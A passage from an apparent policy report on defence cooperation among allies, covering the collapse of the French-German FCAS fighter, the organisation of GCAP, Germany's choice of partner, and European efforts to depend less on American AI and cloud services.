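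How much the alliance contributed to this is uncertain. Soviet engineers started work on a glider of this kind in the 1980s, long before NATO had a base in Romania, so the shield did not start the research. It probably helped to justify the money, and perhaps the decision to field the weapon, but Putin also blamed the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences.

In a smaller example from Ukraine, the American company SpaceX worked with Kyiv early in 2026 to shut Russian forces out of its Starlink satellite network. According to The Strategist, Russia then put more effort into mesh networks, in which nearby drones pass the signal to one another, and these made its drones harder to jam. This cooperation gave Ukraine an advantage but also pushed Russia to improve its own communications.

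Such a case is harder to find in AI research. When Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in 2021, China accused them of intensifying an arms race, but it was objecting mainly to the submarines. Pillar 2 has fielded too little so far to cause much alarm.

### Two European fighters

Allies also compete with one another, most expensively over fighter aircraft. In 2017 France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter by about 2040, and Spain joined in 2019. The system is meant to combine a fighter with accompanying drones and a network to connect them. Britain, Italy and Japan began the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in 2022 and want their fighter ready by 2035.

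France and Germany gave up on the joint FCAS fighter in June 2026. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, wanted to lead the work and protect its technology, while Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, wanted an equal partnership. France also needed the aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany did not, according to Airforce Technology's *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme* (2026). France will now build its own fighter, as it did after leaving the Eurofighter project in 1985.

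The project failed despite a common enemy. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine for more than four years, and both governments wanted a European aircraft partly because they had doubts about the United States. But Dassault still stood to lose just as much by handing its designs to a competitor.

The end of the joint French-German fighter is a smaller loss for military AI than for aviation. A German official told AFP that the "actual core" of FCAS, the network that links aircraft, drones and other systems, would continue, according to Hindustan Times' *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*. Such software can serve separate French and German fighters if the companies agree on how the aircraft exchange data.

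GCAP has made more progress, partly because of how the partners organised it. Trevor Taylor of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2024) inquiry that a Eurofighter company with a question had to ask all the other companies, then the management agency, then every government, and wait for the answer. GCAP has one agency for the three governments, with more power to decide, and one joint company, Edgewing, to design the aircraft.

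The three countries set up the agency by treaty, partly to protect the programme from politics. Lord Robertson, a former British defence secretary and NATO secretary general, told the committee that he had written "Ho ho" beside that aim in his notes. He had reason to doubt it, because the British investment plan that delayed the drone also delayed GCAP, and Britain found the money on the day the programme's cash was due to run out (Kington, 2026, *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*). On 3 July the partners gave Edgewing a contract worth £4.6 billion for the next 18 months.

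Germany must now choose between joining GCAP and starting again with other partners, probably Sweden. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects to decide by the end of March 2027. German officials recently leaned towards a new project because the GCAP partners have already divided the work, leaving less for German companies, according to Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace* (2026). Aviation Week's *German Airbus Workers Reject GCAP Membership* (2026) reports that Airbus workers in Germany have also "firmly rejected" joining. But a new aircraft would arrive in the early 2040s, so choosing a new project to get a bigger share of the contracts could delay the German air force's next aircraft by five years or more.

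Lorenzo Mariani, the head of Leonardo, the Italian company in GCAP, welcomed the money and skills that Germany would bring but warned about the schedule (Kington 2026, *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing*). Under the French rule of thumb, going from three partners to four would lengthen a 13-year programme by a little over a year. Hartley and Braddon found no evidence for such an effect, but their data included no country that joined after the others had shared out the work.

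If GCAP fails, Europe will still have a French fighter in development, but several countries are paying separately for similar research. Preller thinks this leaves Europe weaker even when its budgets rise (*What Europe's Fighter Jet Programmes reveal about Defence Coordination*, 2026).

While Germany weighs its options for a new fighter, the German company Quantum Systems is already building a 480 km/h interceptor drone at scale in Ukraine, a partner at war, according to a news item beside Shephard Media's *Germany could secure greater influence through sixth-generation fighter partnership*. A cheap interceptor is much simpler than a stealth fighter, and one company can make it without a treaty.

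### Doubts about America

Canada became GCAP's first observer in July 2026. It has no vote and has not promised to buy the aircraft, but it can take part in classified talks. Gökmen (2026) writes in *Canada joins fighter jet program with UK, Italy, Japan as observer* that the move fits Prime Minister Mark Carney's policy of relying less on the United States for defence. Doubt about one ally can therefore lead a country to share more with others.

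Allies tend to share less once a danger has passed, as the United States did with Britain in 1946, but they can also stop sharing while the danger continues. In March 2025, after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in public at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, although the war had not eased. Ukraine's forces immediately lost information used to aim weapons and warn of Russian attacks, whereas the effects of a break in joint research might take years to show.

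European governments have the same worry about American AI and cloud services, which store data and run software in the supplier's data centres. Synergy Research Group estimates that American companies held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025 and European companies about 15%. In June, European governments saw from the order on Anthropic's models how quickly Washington could act.

France has gone furthest in building an alternative to American AI models for its armed forces. In January 2026, its defence ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral on infrastructure that France controls. The French army is accepting models that are weaker today than the best American ones in exchange for models that the US government cannot switch off.

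Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The four largest American cloud companies spent that much about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. £500 million could pay for useful military software, but not for a rival to the leading American models.

Another solution is to buy American technology and isolate it. In November 2025 NATO ordered a Google cloud system for its joint training and analysis centre with Ukraine, in Poland. The system runs without a connection to the public internet or Google's network, so Google cannot simply turn it off remotely. NATO will still depend on Google for updates, and old software quickly becomes less useful in a war where weapons change every few weeks.

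Both Washington and the companies affect which allied governments can use the strongest American models, since some models go only to chosen partners. Allied governments have again been able to buy the models on general sale since the June order ended. Britain has an unusual advantage because its AI Security Institute has tested some American models before their release since 2024. British officials learn from these tests what the models can do, but testing a model does not give a British headquarters the right to run it.
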